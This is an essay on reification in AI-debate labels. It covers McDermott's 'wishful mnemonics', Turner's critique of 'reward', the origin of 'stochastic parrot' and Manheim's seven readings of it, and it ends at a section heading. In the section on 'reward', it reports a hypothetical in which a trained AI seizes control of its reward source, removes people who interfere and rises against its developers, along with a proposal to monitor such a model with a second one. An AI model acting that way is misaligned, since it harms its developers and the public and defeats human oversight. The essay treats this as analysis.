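# Reification in the labels of AI risk skeptics: "stochastic parrot" and "doomer"

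## What does it mean to say that a name reifies an idea?

Reification is the error of treating an abstraction, a guess or a summary as a real and established thing, often because it has a name. Philosophers described this error long before language models existed. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are often accused of it. Their critics say that they give conjectures vivid names, such as "foom", "treacherous turn" and "sharp left turn", and then reason as if the names stood for known phenomena. Skeptics use vivid names too. "Stochastic parrot" is a 2021 phrase for a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further. The phrase describes such a model as a system that recombines linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. "Doomer" is a label, often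 pejorative, for someone who thinks that AI may or will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Whether these labels involve the same error depends on exactly how reification is defined.

In an 1869 note to his edition of his father's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, John Stuart Mill observed that people tend to assume anything with a name must exist as a separate entity. He added that when they fail to find the entity, they seldom give up this assumption and instead decide that the entity must be especially mysterious.

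The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the error its standard name, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). His main example, from physics, was "simple location", the seventeenth-century idea that the position of each bit of matter at a given instant can be fully described without mentioning any other place or time. Whitehead admired the idea as a research tool, but objected that philosophers took it for the most concrete description of nature available, when people had reached it only by leaving out most of what they experience. One result was a puzzle about induction. If nothing in the present arrangement of matter refers to any other time, observing the present gives no grounds for expecting anything in particular of the future.

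Whitehead did not think physicists should have done without the abstraction. "You cannot think without abstractions", he wrote, and he concluded that people should keep revising the ones they use. Every abstract term leaves things out, so an objection to one has to show that somebody forgot what it leaves out and drew a conclusion that depends on the omission.

The best-known modern use of the charge concerns intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical technique called factor analysis. In the simplest model, a person's standardized score on test *i* is

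*xᵢ* = *λᵢ* *g* + *eᵢ*

where *g* is a single number for each person, *λᵢ* measures how closely test *i* tracks it, and *eᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to that test. If the leftovers are unrelated to one another and to *g*, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their *λ*s. Two tests with values of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. When one factor reproduces a whole table of correlations tolerably well, psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*.

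The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had turned this summary into a thing, a single and largely inherited quantity in the head that could be used to rank people. The arithmetic alone does not justify that step. Gould noted that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies had all risen together for years. A factor analysis of those figures would also yield a strong first factor, but nobody would think it corresponded to a real entity.

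Arthur Jensen (1982), an intelligence researcher whom Gould had attacked, restated the charge of reification as the conversion of an abstract concept into a "unitary thing", and rejected it. According to Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), which is openly hostile to Gould, Jensen complained that Gould was refuting positions that no scholar of intelligence held, and the psychologist John Carroll argued that Gould had misunderstood the purpose of factor analysis. Another critic in the same article, James Sanders, thought Gould had tied his argument to anti-racism to smear his opponents. Regardless of who is right about *g*, a psychologist can use it daily as a summary and know that it is one. To answer Jensen, a critic has to find a step in the psychologist's reasoning that works only if *g* is more than a summary.

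### Two faults and some near relations

In the debate over AI, "reification" covers two different mistakes. One is to treat a hypothesis as a fact. Someone conjectures that language models work in a certain way, or that AI systems will one day fail in a certain way. The conjecture gets a name, and later speakers use the name as though the question were settled. The mistake usually shows in the direction of inference. Someone who says "The model fails on these problems, so perhaps it is only matching patterns" is reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis. A speaker who instead says "It cannot have solved the problem, because it only matches patterns" is using the hypothesis to dismiss evidence, so results that should test the hypothesis no longer can.

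The other mistake is to treat a belief as a kind of person. Ruby, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, called this "reification of identity" in a post about the word "doomer". A person holds a view on present evidence and might drop it next year, but the label makes it look like a fixed trait. Marxist writers have long used "reification" for a similar process, in which relations between people come to look like inherent attributes of the people themselves. Readers can examine the arguments that lead someone to expect a catastrophe, but if they think she expects it because she is that sort of person, reading her arguments seems pointless.

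Reifying an idea is different from being rude. A polite technical term can reify an idea, and an insult may not express any hypothesis at all. Reification also differs from vagueness, since people can use a vague word while knowing that it is vague. Caricature is different again, because it misreports what an opponent believes, and a critic can correct it by quoting the opponent. A single label may well combine several of these faults, but showing that it is rude does not show that it reifies anything. Much of the complaint about labels on both sides of the AI debate confuses the two.

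### From UNDERSTAND to "reward"

In AI, the charge first came from within the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, this was one of three mistakes he focused on.

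McDermott granted that the habit makes sense in ordinary programming, where it began. There it helps to name code after its purpose, because everyone knows what it is to sort a list and the only open question is how to do it efficiently. But nobody in 1976 knew how to make a machine understand anything. A researcher who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND had therefore assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and was likely to mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding. Alternatively, the researcher could name it for what it does, for instance NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Readers could then see the underlying theory, that finding intersections in a network of nodes amounts to understanding, and decide whether to believe it.

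He also criticized Conniver, a programming language he had worked on, for calling multiple databases "contexts", because the name made understanding a sentence in context sound easy. He thought the government might still have been paying for "mechanical translation" if the people working on it had given it a more modest name, such as word-by-word text manipulation. He ended by guessing that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults".

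The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later took up the phrase, making "the lure of wishful mnemonics" the third fallacy in her essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, as the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. Mitchell is skeptical about both the abilities of current systems and the risk of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, had already given the same warning about suggestive names in an essay called "Dreams of AI Design", which *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design*, a later discussion thread, dates to 26 August 2008. He criticized would-be designers who name a component after a mental faculty and mistake the name for a mechanism. One reader compared this to confusing a variable named "five" with the number 5.

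Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend), applied the warning to his own field in a 2024 post. He wrote that he and his colleagues had read Yudkowsky's essay and made the same mistakes anyway. His list of suspect terms includes "agent", "utility", "optimization pressure" and "power-seeking", as well as common machine learning terms such as "training" and "hallucination". He also made the much larger claim that a lot of the case for accidents with AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games".

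"Reward" is one of his better examples, because the mechanism is simple enough to write down. In reinforcement learning a program tries an action, a scoring procedure returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the program. The number is the reward. In one of the most basic versions the adjustment is

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · *R* · ∇ log *π*(*a*)

Here *θ* is the network's internal settings, *a* is the action it took, *π*(*a*) is the probability it had given that action, *α* is the step size and *R* is the reward. The last factor is the direction to move the settings to make the action more likely next time. *R* determines how far to move, and a negative *R* reverses the direction.

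Suppose a program chooses between two buttons. It has one adjustable score for each button, turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and starts at 50 percent for each. It presses the left button. With *α* set to 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of pressing left again to about 73 percent. A reward of 2 would raise it to about 88 percent, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged. The program never receives a prize, and in this basic setup the reward number is not one of its inputs.

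The statement that engineers trained a system "to maximize reward" describes the training algorithm. That the resulting system wants reward is a hypothesis, and the training equation doesn't determine whether it is true. Readers easily confuse the two because, in everyday English, a reward is something the recipient wants. They may then conclude that a capable enough system would seize control of whatever issues the reward and get rid of anyone who might interfere. But the same training history could produce a network that pursues high scores, one that pursues something that happened to accompany high scores, such as its graders' approval, or one with a collection of habits triggered by different situations. Turner's summary was that reward shapes the AI, but the AI probably won't try to maximize reward.

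Turner's readers accepted much of this but disputed what followed from it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that many of the terms are suggestive and that this is bad, but he saw hardly any evidence that the case for risk depends on them. He tested this on a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which developers train a powerful model called Alex by reinforcement learning, and which ends in an uprising against them. Cotra admits in the scenario that "maximize reward" is ambiguous, but argues that taking over would be the best move under most readings. Greenblatt proposed replacing "reward" throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and said the argument would still hold. Turner disagreed because he thought Cotra would find it harder, without the word, to justify singling out particular guesses about which long-term goals the system would acquire.

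Greenblatt has the stronger case on the narrow point, since people can still state and attack the reworded argument. He attacked it himself with an objection that doesn't depend on vocabulary, which is that developers could train a second copy of the model on labeled examples of bad behavior and use it to monitor the first. Turner is still right on a smaller point. In the reworded version, the idea that a system would come to care about whatever had resulted in reinforcement looks like one possibility among several, so a reader is more likely to ask for reasons to favor it.

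Other commenters worried about the policing of words. One uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, and did not want to keep proving that no inner consciousness was involved. This commenter argued that if a term has led somebody into a bad inference, the critic can unpack the term and show the bad step, and until then should assume that the speaker is not confused. Another feared that enough careless examples would discredit careful authors too. A third reported meeting the confusions mostly among newcomers and much less among senior researchers, though this is one person's impression and the commenter guessed that Turner would dispute it. Another observation was that people judge a name by what they already believe, so that an optimist about AI sees a term that biases readers toward a false conclusion where a pessimist sees a helpful metaphor that readers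 occasionally take too literally. If that is right, feeling that the other side's vocabulary is loaded is poor evidence that it reifies anything.

### Who the skeptics are

In this report, an AI risk skeptic is someone who doubts that AI is likely to cause human extinction or take over. These skeptics agree on little else.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who introduced "stochastic parrot" in 2021, are harsh critics of the AI industry. They object to the energy that large models already consume, the prejudices the models absorb from their training text, and how easily people mistake fluent output for understanding. Critics of this kind think that talk of extinction exaggerates the technology and distracts from those harms. Accelerationists in industry, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, think instead that AI is enormously powerful and good, and that the real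 danger lies in slowing it down. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist who belongs to neither camp, has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people who expect it to are projecting human motives onto machines. Doubts about the standard arguments also come from inside alignment research, including from Turner, who wrote that others perceive him as "an Optimist".

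These differences affect who could be responsible for misusing which label. An accelerationist who expects language models to transform the economy has little reason to claim that they only parrot. Bender is not responsible for how an investor uses "doomer". A critic who collects the worst uses of both labels and attributes them to "the skeptics" is treating people as a single group when most of them would reject the association, which is itself a small reification.

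### Four questions to put to a name

McDermott's renaming trick and Greenblatt's substitution suggest a test that applies equally to the names used by both sides. The four questions below are original to this reference and are not an established test.

1. What must be true for the name to apply?
2. What does the name presuppose beyond that?
3. What evidence would make its users withdraw it?
4. Does the argument still work when a description replaces the name?

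They separate the sound use of *g* from the unsound one fairly well. The name applies if scores on many mental tests correlate positively and a single factor accounts for much of the pattern, and both conditions hold. Talk of a person "having" a lot of *g* often also presupposes a single underlying cause. Evidence against that cause is at least conceivable, since the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed early in the twentieth century that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small, independent abilities. The claim that people who do well on some of these tests tend to do well on others survives substitution without loss, but the claim that we should look for the part of the brain that contains *g* does not.

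The third question is usually the hardest to answer, because people rarely say in advance what would make them give up a word. Often the only evidence is whether they responded to an awkward result by narrowing the claim or by reinterpreting the result so that the name still fitted. Mill's remark about mysterious entities describes the second response.

One of Turner's commenters identified a weakness in the fourth. Replacing "agent" with "system trained by reinforcement learning" is precise but may be wrong, since nobody yet has a satisfactory general account of what an agent is. A bad paraphrase can make a sound argument look empty, or hide a real uncertainty behind technical wording. The description therefore has to be one that people who use the name would accept. Another commenter suggested asking them for a typical example and going through the argument with it, which avoids the need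 for a definition.

The questions change slightly when a label applies to people. For the label to apply, the person must hold a certain belief, and the third question becomes whether the label would stop applying if the person changed their mind. Substitution then means stating the belief instead of the label, with its probability and reasons if the person has given any, and checking whether the criticism still applies.

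## What does "stochastic parrot" claim?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" grew out of an argument about meaning. After Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, researchers and journalists began to write that such models "understood" or "comprehended" language. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought these claims were wrong in principle. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. A year later, Bender and different co-authors built on this argument and introduced the phrase.

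### The octopus

Bender and Koller start from definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) where a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. An intent might be to inform somebody, to ask for something or to be sociable. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* given *e*.

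A listener does this by retrieving the conventional meaning of the words, which is the same in every context, and then using what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess what he wants. If a photographer asks her to "do a Napoleon", she has to work out that he wants her hand inside her coat. A file of text, however large, contains only members of *E*, not the intents or the objects and events that the intents concern. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody could reconstruct the pairs from the expressions alone.

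They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns. It notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately, though it has never seen the things the words refer to. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

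O gets through the small talk, because that only requires coherent text. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. O replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is what B used to say when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she survived. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

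The argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. They also discussed a model trained on all the Java code published on GitHub. They thought it absurd to expect this model to run a program, since it would have seen code without inputs or outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. This concession is hard to confine to Java, because ordinary web pages are also full of questions with answers and problems with worked solutions.

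They made two claims. The first is that text by itself does not contain meaning, which follows from their definition of meaning as a relation to intents. The second is a prediction about behavior, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Someone could accept the definition and still expect the octopus to say something helpful about the bear.

### The 2021 paper

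Other people had compared language models to parrots before the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared. The philosopher Regina Rini used "statistical parrot" in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Askell, Chalmers and colleagues, 2020), a set of short essays. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, spoke of "randomized parrots". The version that became common comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics at the time. The paper lists another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". She is a different person from Melanie Mitchell, who revived McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics".

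"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked what harm the growth of language models was doing and who would suffer it. BERT had 340 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and by 2021 Google had a model with 1.6 trillion. The paper cited an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It argued that much of the harm from climate change would fall on people whose languages the models did not cover.

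"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and two thirds of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Another data set left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. The paper argues that this also suppressed a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people. It proposes that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

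The remaining worries were about how fluent text affects readers. Extremists could use it to fill a message board with invented sympathizers. Fluency can also hide mistakes, as when Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. Most of these points would hold even if language models understood every word, so a person can reject the claim that they are stochastic parrots and still accept most of the paper.

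"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines the term in a passage on why people find machine text meaningful. The authors argued that people interpret language by modeling the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, even when the writer is a stranger. A language model's text, they wrote, is not grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world" or any model of what the reader is thinking. They argued that it could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine is unable to do so. They concluded that a language model, contrary to appearances, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

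"Stochastic" means governed by probability. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a newsletter post, explains the word with poker, where nobody can predict a single hand but many hands together follow a known distribution. A language model likewise assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

Two details in Bender and colleagues' paper complicate the usual reading. In a footnote, they distinguished real communicative intent from software that merely steers a model toward a certain topic or style. They suggested asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output, a question that measuring the model's abilities could not answer. Near the end of the paper, they discussed speech recognition, where a language model helps to choose between candidate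 transcriptions, and asked how to limit the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" while still using them for speech recognition. That wording implies that whether a model is a stochastic parrot depends on how it is used.

### From a title to a general name

The press covered the paper before it was published. *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's web page of press coverage, includes an MIT Technology Review article of December 4, 2020, about the paper "that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Two years later, soon after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which Tyson, in *LLM?*, traces to the paper. Altman jokingly accepts the name but removes the criticism, because if people are stochastic parrots too, then a stochastic parrot can understand. Bender rejects the comparison. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*,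 she replies that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate.

In January 2024 the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI word of 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "hallucination". By then the phrase had also inspired a computer game and an illustrated essay in the New Yorker, according to *stochastic parrots day* by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. The linguist Ben Zimmer, who helped run the vote, wrote about it in a Wall Street Journal column, which Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reproduces. He said skeptics use the phrase "to point out that large language models are not capable of understanding language". The words "point out" presuppose that this claim is true, but in Bender and Koller it was the conclusion of a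 disputed argument, which they defended against five objections.

Newspapers have since changed the phrase's meaning as well. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) says the phrase stresses that models probabilistically repeat their training data, and credits it to a different study from the one Bender wrote with Gebru. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) applies it to chatbots like ChatGPT, which it says have learned to repeat whatever is most likely in a conversation without understanding any of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) describes recombining pieces of text, which is different from repeating it. It also defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, whereas developers give chatbots further training, often on people's ratings of their answers.

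Like journalists, Bender has made this extension. She has told lecture audiences that an LLM learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next, and has applied the idea to ChatGPT. In their book *The AI Con*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna prefer the name "synthetic text extruding machine". Extruding means forcing material through a shaped opening, as factories do with plastic or pasta. The name makes no explicit statement about meaning, but it still suggests that a model does little with its material except squeeze it.

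### What two of the authors say now

In a March 2026 blog post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", Margaret Mitchell applies the phrase only to LLMs, and not to AI systems, which are products that may contain an LLM along with much else. She says that training is stochastic because the algorithm that adjusts the model works on random samples of the data, and that it involves parroting because the model is rewarded for predicting what comes next in a piece of text. She adds that developers do not design LLMs to repeat text verbatim, but that LLMs parrot shorter spans, depending on how probable they are as a continuation. She says the phrase was meant to name an error in logic: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent.

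In May 2026, Bender clarified that "stochastic parrot" is a description or a metaphor, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis, so nobody can disprove it. She has also said that other people turned it into an insult and that she did not mean it as one. Earlier, she had told Zimmer that those who take offense do so on behalf of machines they have anthropomorphized and "maybe identified with". But people have used "parrot" as an unflattering word for someone who repeats things without understanding since soon after the bird's name entered English in the sixteenth century, so the offense is easy to explain without her theory. Rudeness is a separate fault from reification, though, and Bender's main point deserves consideration even if the phrase is rude.

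### Can the description be false?

Much supports Bender's reading of the phrase as a metaphor. People judge metaphors by whether they are apt, and it would be odd to test one by experiment. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an earlier journal interview with Bender, already treats the phrase as a metaphor and includes a question about how it has shaped debate, so she did not invent this reading recently to escape unfavorable results. If meaning requires communicative intent, and a program that scores possible next words has no intent of its own, then it produces text without reference to meaning, however well it does on tests.

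The awkward phrase is "any model of the world", which looks like a claim about what the machine contains. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic who went through the passage sentence by sentence, offers the most careful defense of it. He argues that the phrase describes what the *text* is grounded in, which is narrower than everything inside the model. A trained model may have a world of its own, built from the way people write, but that world is a picture of language and does not update as events happen. If a chatbot looks up a timetable and correctly reports that a train has left, it has received the state of the train as more text and responded with more text. Salvaggio grants that this is useful but thinks it changes little about meaning.

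The opposing case begins with Bender's phrase "a description or a metaphor". A description is different from a metaphor, and it can be wrong, as when someone describes a whale as a fish. The 2021 sentence has the form of a correction, in which the authors tell readers what a language model is, contrary to how it seems.

Bender and colleagues also gave evidence, writing that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, "as can be shown by" altering the tests to remove misleading cues. In one experiment they cited, BERT had done surprisingly well at judging arguments. Researchers then added a negated copy of each item, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. This is good evidence that BERT had been exploiting those words. But if that drop supports the claim that language models don't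 understand language, then a model that kept its score on the altered test would count against the claim at least a little.

The definition of meaning doesn't justify the phrase "any model of the world" either. A network trained only on written records of chess games might keep an internal record of where the pieces stand and use it to choose its next move, or it might rely on moves that often follow one another. Neither possibility involves an intention to communicate, so the definition can't be used to decide between them. The answer depends on the network, and researchers have run experiments of this kind. If an experiment found an internal record of the board, Salvaggio's reading would hold only if the model were required to track the present state of the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the word "any". Salvaggio is least comfortable with the claim about the reader's state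 of mind. He notes that companies adjust their models using human ratings, so in a sense a whole industry calibrates the text to an imagined reader.

Bender is right about communicative intent, where the dispute is mostly over concepts, and she is entitled to her metaphor. Her defense fails for the claims about models of the world and of the reader, which are factual on any ordinary reading and could turn out false. If no finding can count against the metaphor, it gives no information about what a model will be able to do next year, so people who defend it this way cannot also cite it as a reason to expect failure. Bender also holds other people's metaphors to a demanding standard. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott against words like "reasoning" and warn that metaphors are "seductive, because they create an impression of understanding".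 A reader can get that impression from "parrot" as easily as from "reasoning".

### Seven claims under one name

The authors describe the phrase differently, and other people also use it for different things. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), David Manheim, who works on AI risk, separated seven claims and gave each one verdict for the time of the original paper and another for the present.

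| Version | What it claims | Verdict then | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | An LLM is a chain of statistical transitions between tokens | Never alive | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching left behind by training | Wounded | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | The internal process is of the wrong type to be reasoning | Alive | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | An LLM cannot really update its beliefs | Alive | Dead |
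| Teleological | An LLM has no real goals | Alive | Ill |
| Social normative | An LLM is not accountable and has no social role as a giver of reasons | Alive | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | Minds need some non-computational ingredient | Immortal but incorporeal | Unkillable |

Manheim finds three of them in the 2021 paper: the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social normative versions. The optimization-artifact version is the easiest to test because it implies that performance will collapse on unfamiliar problems. Manheim thinks LLMs' expert-level work in research mathematics has made it very weak. The unreasoning version depends on what reasoning is. If reasoning means giving the right outputs for the right inputs across many situations, LLMs increasingly qualify. If it requires a particular mechanism, critics have to specify which one. He credits the cognitive scientist Gary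 Marcus with doing so, since Marcus holds that reasoning needs explicit symbols and treats this as an empirical claim that could be wrong. The social normative version is "caged" because it concerns status. Even a system that reasoned flawlessly would fail the test if society declined to hold it accountable, so failing it doesn't show that a system reasons badly.

He is right about the frozen version, but not quite right about the history. He says that Bender and colleagues could not have seen evidence in 2021 of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. But they mentioned few-shot and zero-shot learning, the usual names for it in work on GPT-3, and described it as retraining on very small data sets. This suggests that they had read the evidence and misjudged it.

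The Markovian version caused the most argument. The standard language models before neural networks were n-gram models, which look at the last few words and count what followed them in the training text:

P(*sat* | *the cat*) = count("the cat sat") / count("the cat")

If "the cat" appears 1,000 times and is followed by "sat" 200 times, the probability of "sat" coming next is 0.2. A simple model of this type can only continue a phrase in ways somebody has already written. Such a model is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. "Stitching together" observed sequences describes it almost literally. Manheim says the phrase fits these older models and that LLMs "are not Markovian".

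Strictly speaking, many LLMs are Markov chains, because a program that reads a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text) and then emits one more satisfies the definition. Its state, however, is the entire passage it is reading. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 at a time, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible passages, a number with about 4,700 digits. Almost none of those passages occur in any training text, so the model can't get its probabilities by counting and has to work them out in some other way. Manheim is therefore wrong to deny that LLMs are Markov chains, but right that a table of past frequencies cannot explain what an LLM does.

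One commenter saw no reason to think that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) equated LLMs with Markov chains. The commenter took the paper to mean only that a model fresh from its first round of training predicts the next piece of text from what came before. That is correct, but it no longer covers models that have had further training. The paper supports the commenter's view. It notes that n-gram models usually look at five words or fewer and that newer models take in far longer passages, but it treats this difference as irrelevant to meaning because both kinds of model learn by predicting text. If the paper made a mistake, it was to describe newer models in words that suit n-gram models.

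The same commenter thought the list should include grounding, the claim that words must connect to things in the world, which is what the catapult and the bear were about. The commenter also wanted to separate the descriptive and prescriptive versions of every claim. For example, before LLMs, linguists could reasonably theorize that only speakers in a shared social setting would be able to use language. A machine that uses language well is evidence against that descriptive theory, but not against the prescriptive version, in which machines cannot use language by definition. The commenter had the impression that skeptics have moved toward the prescriptive versions as models improved. As an example of an earlier, bolder claim, the commenter recalled Bender and Koller saying that no pure language model could complete the sentence "Three plus five equals".

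Manheim's most serious charge is that the people who use the phrase form a conflationary alliance, a term that the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined for a group held together by a word that its members understand differently. When people say that LLMs are just stochastic parrots, one means that they are simple, another that nobody is accountable for what they produce, and a third that they have no goals. The three seem to agree, but they would give different advice and would change their minds on different evidence. A critic who loses the argument on one version can move to another without admitting it. Manheim adds that none of this has to be intentional.

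The statements from Mitchell and Bender confirm that the phrase is ambiguous. There is less evidence for an alliance. Manheim sorts the versions by the kind of critic each would appeal to, but he does not document anyone retreating from one version to another after a defeat. Marcus, his most detailed example, has stuck to a testable position. Bender's 2026 statement comes closest to the move Manheim describes, at least for readers who took the 2021 sentence as a claim about how the machine works. Manheim also disputes Mitchell's account of what the phrase was for, but hers is more convincing, because the whole passage leading up to the definition is about readers who find a mind behind fluent text because they can't help looking for one.

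### The authors' use and the popular use

In the paper's sense, the name applies only to a system that learned by predicting text and that produces text which expresses no intent of its own and which nobody answers for. A bare language model in 2021 met these conditions. A chatbot is a harder case, because it has had other kinds of training and because a company might be made to answer for what it produces. In popular use, the system only has to choose likely continuations of text. Every LLM that writes one piece at a time does that, even one that can prove theorems.

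The authors' use of the term presupposes a theory of meaning that many scholars do not share. *mapping latent spaces*, an essay on language models and the study of culture, points out that historians find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. A historian therefore need not be shocked that a model's text lacks communicative intent. The authors also presupposed that nothing in the network serves as a model of the world. Popular users add that choosing likely continuations is *all* that happens. This is the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns, such as the statistics of which tokens occur together, are enough to explain everything a model does. It does not follow from the weak condition that makes the name apply, because a person asked for the next line of a proof can also be said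 to choose a likely continuation, and may have to understand the proof to find it.

Bender and Mitchell now differ on what evidence would make them withdraw the name. Bender recognizes none, although in 2020 she and Koller described a test that the octopus was supposed to fail. Mitchell has narrowed the name by exempting AI systems. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio similarly proposes replacing the parrot with "stochastic flocks" as a description of agentic systems, in which several models and tools work on a task together. Popular users of the name rarely state any conditions for withdrawing it, but the claim they add can be tested against evidence in a way that Bender's metaphor cannot. That claim would be hard to defend if models reliably solved problems unlike anything in their training data, or if researchers found a working record of the situation inside a network and could change its answers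 by editing that record.

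## How has the claim that language models only parrot fared against the evidence?

Bender and Koller made one prediction that anybody could check. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". When it failed, they called the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". A pure LM is a model trained only to predict text. The word "current" weakens the prediction a little, but their reasoning did not depend on the date, because they thought that arithmetic, like the octopus's bear problem, required a link between words and something outside the text.

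The prediction failed almost at once. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a pure language model in this sense. With no examples in its prompt, it got 77 percent of two-digit additions right. With a few dozen worked examples, it got 100 percent of two-digit and 80 percent of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so it cannot have been reciting most of the answers. Some of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a calculation error than a failure of memory.

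Six years later, the models are working on harder problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had been trying to settle since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible in general. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. They published a deterministic algorithm that finds the links with the lowest total weight needed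 to connect a network, and that runs in time proportional to the network's size. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. Lean checks the logic of a proof, so plausible wording is not enough, and a model cannot copy a construction that nobody has written down. But OpenAI's recent models have had a great deal of training beyond text prediction, so their proofs, unlike GPT-3's arithmetic, are not evidence about pure language models. The software around a model may also explain some of the success. AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with an automatic scorer, matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes the novelty in such cases to search guided by the scorer, and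 not to the model alone. A famous proof is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because nobody can list the familiar patterns that might have helped the model produce it.

### Translating a sentence into digits

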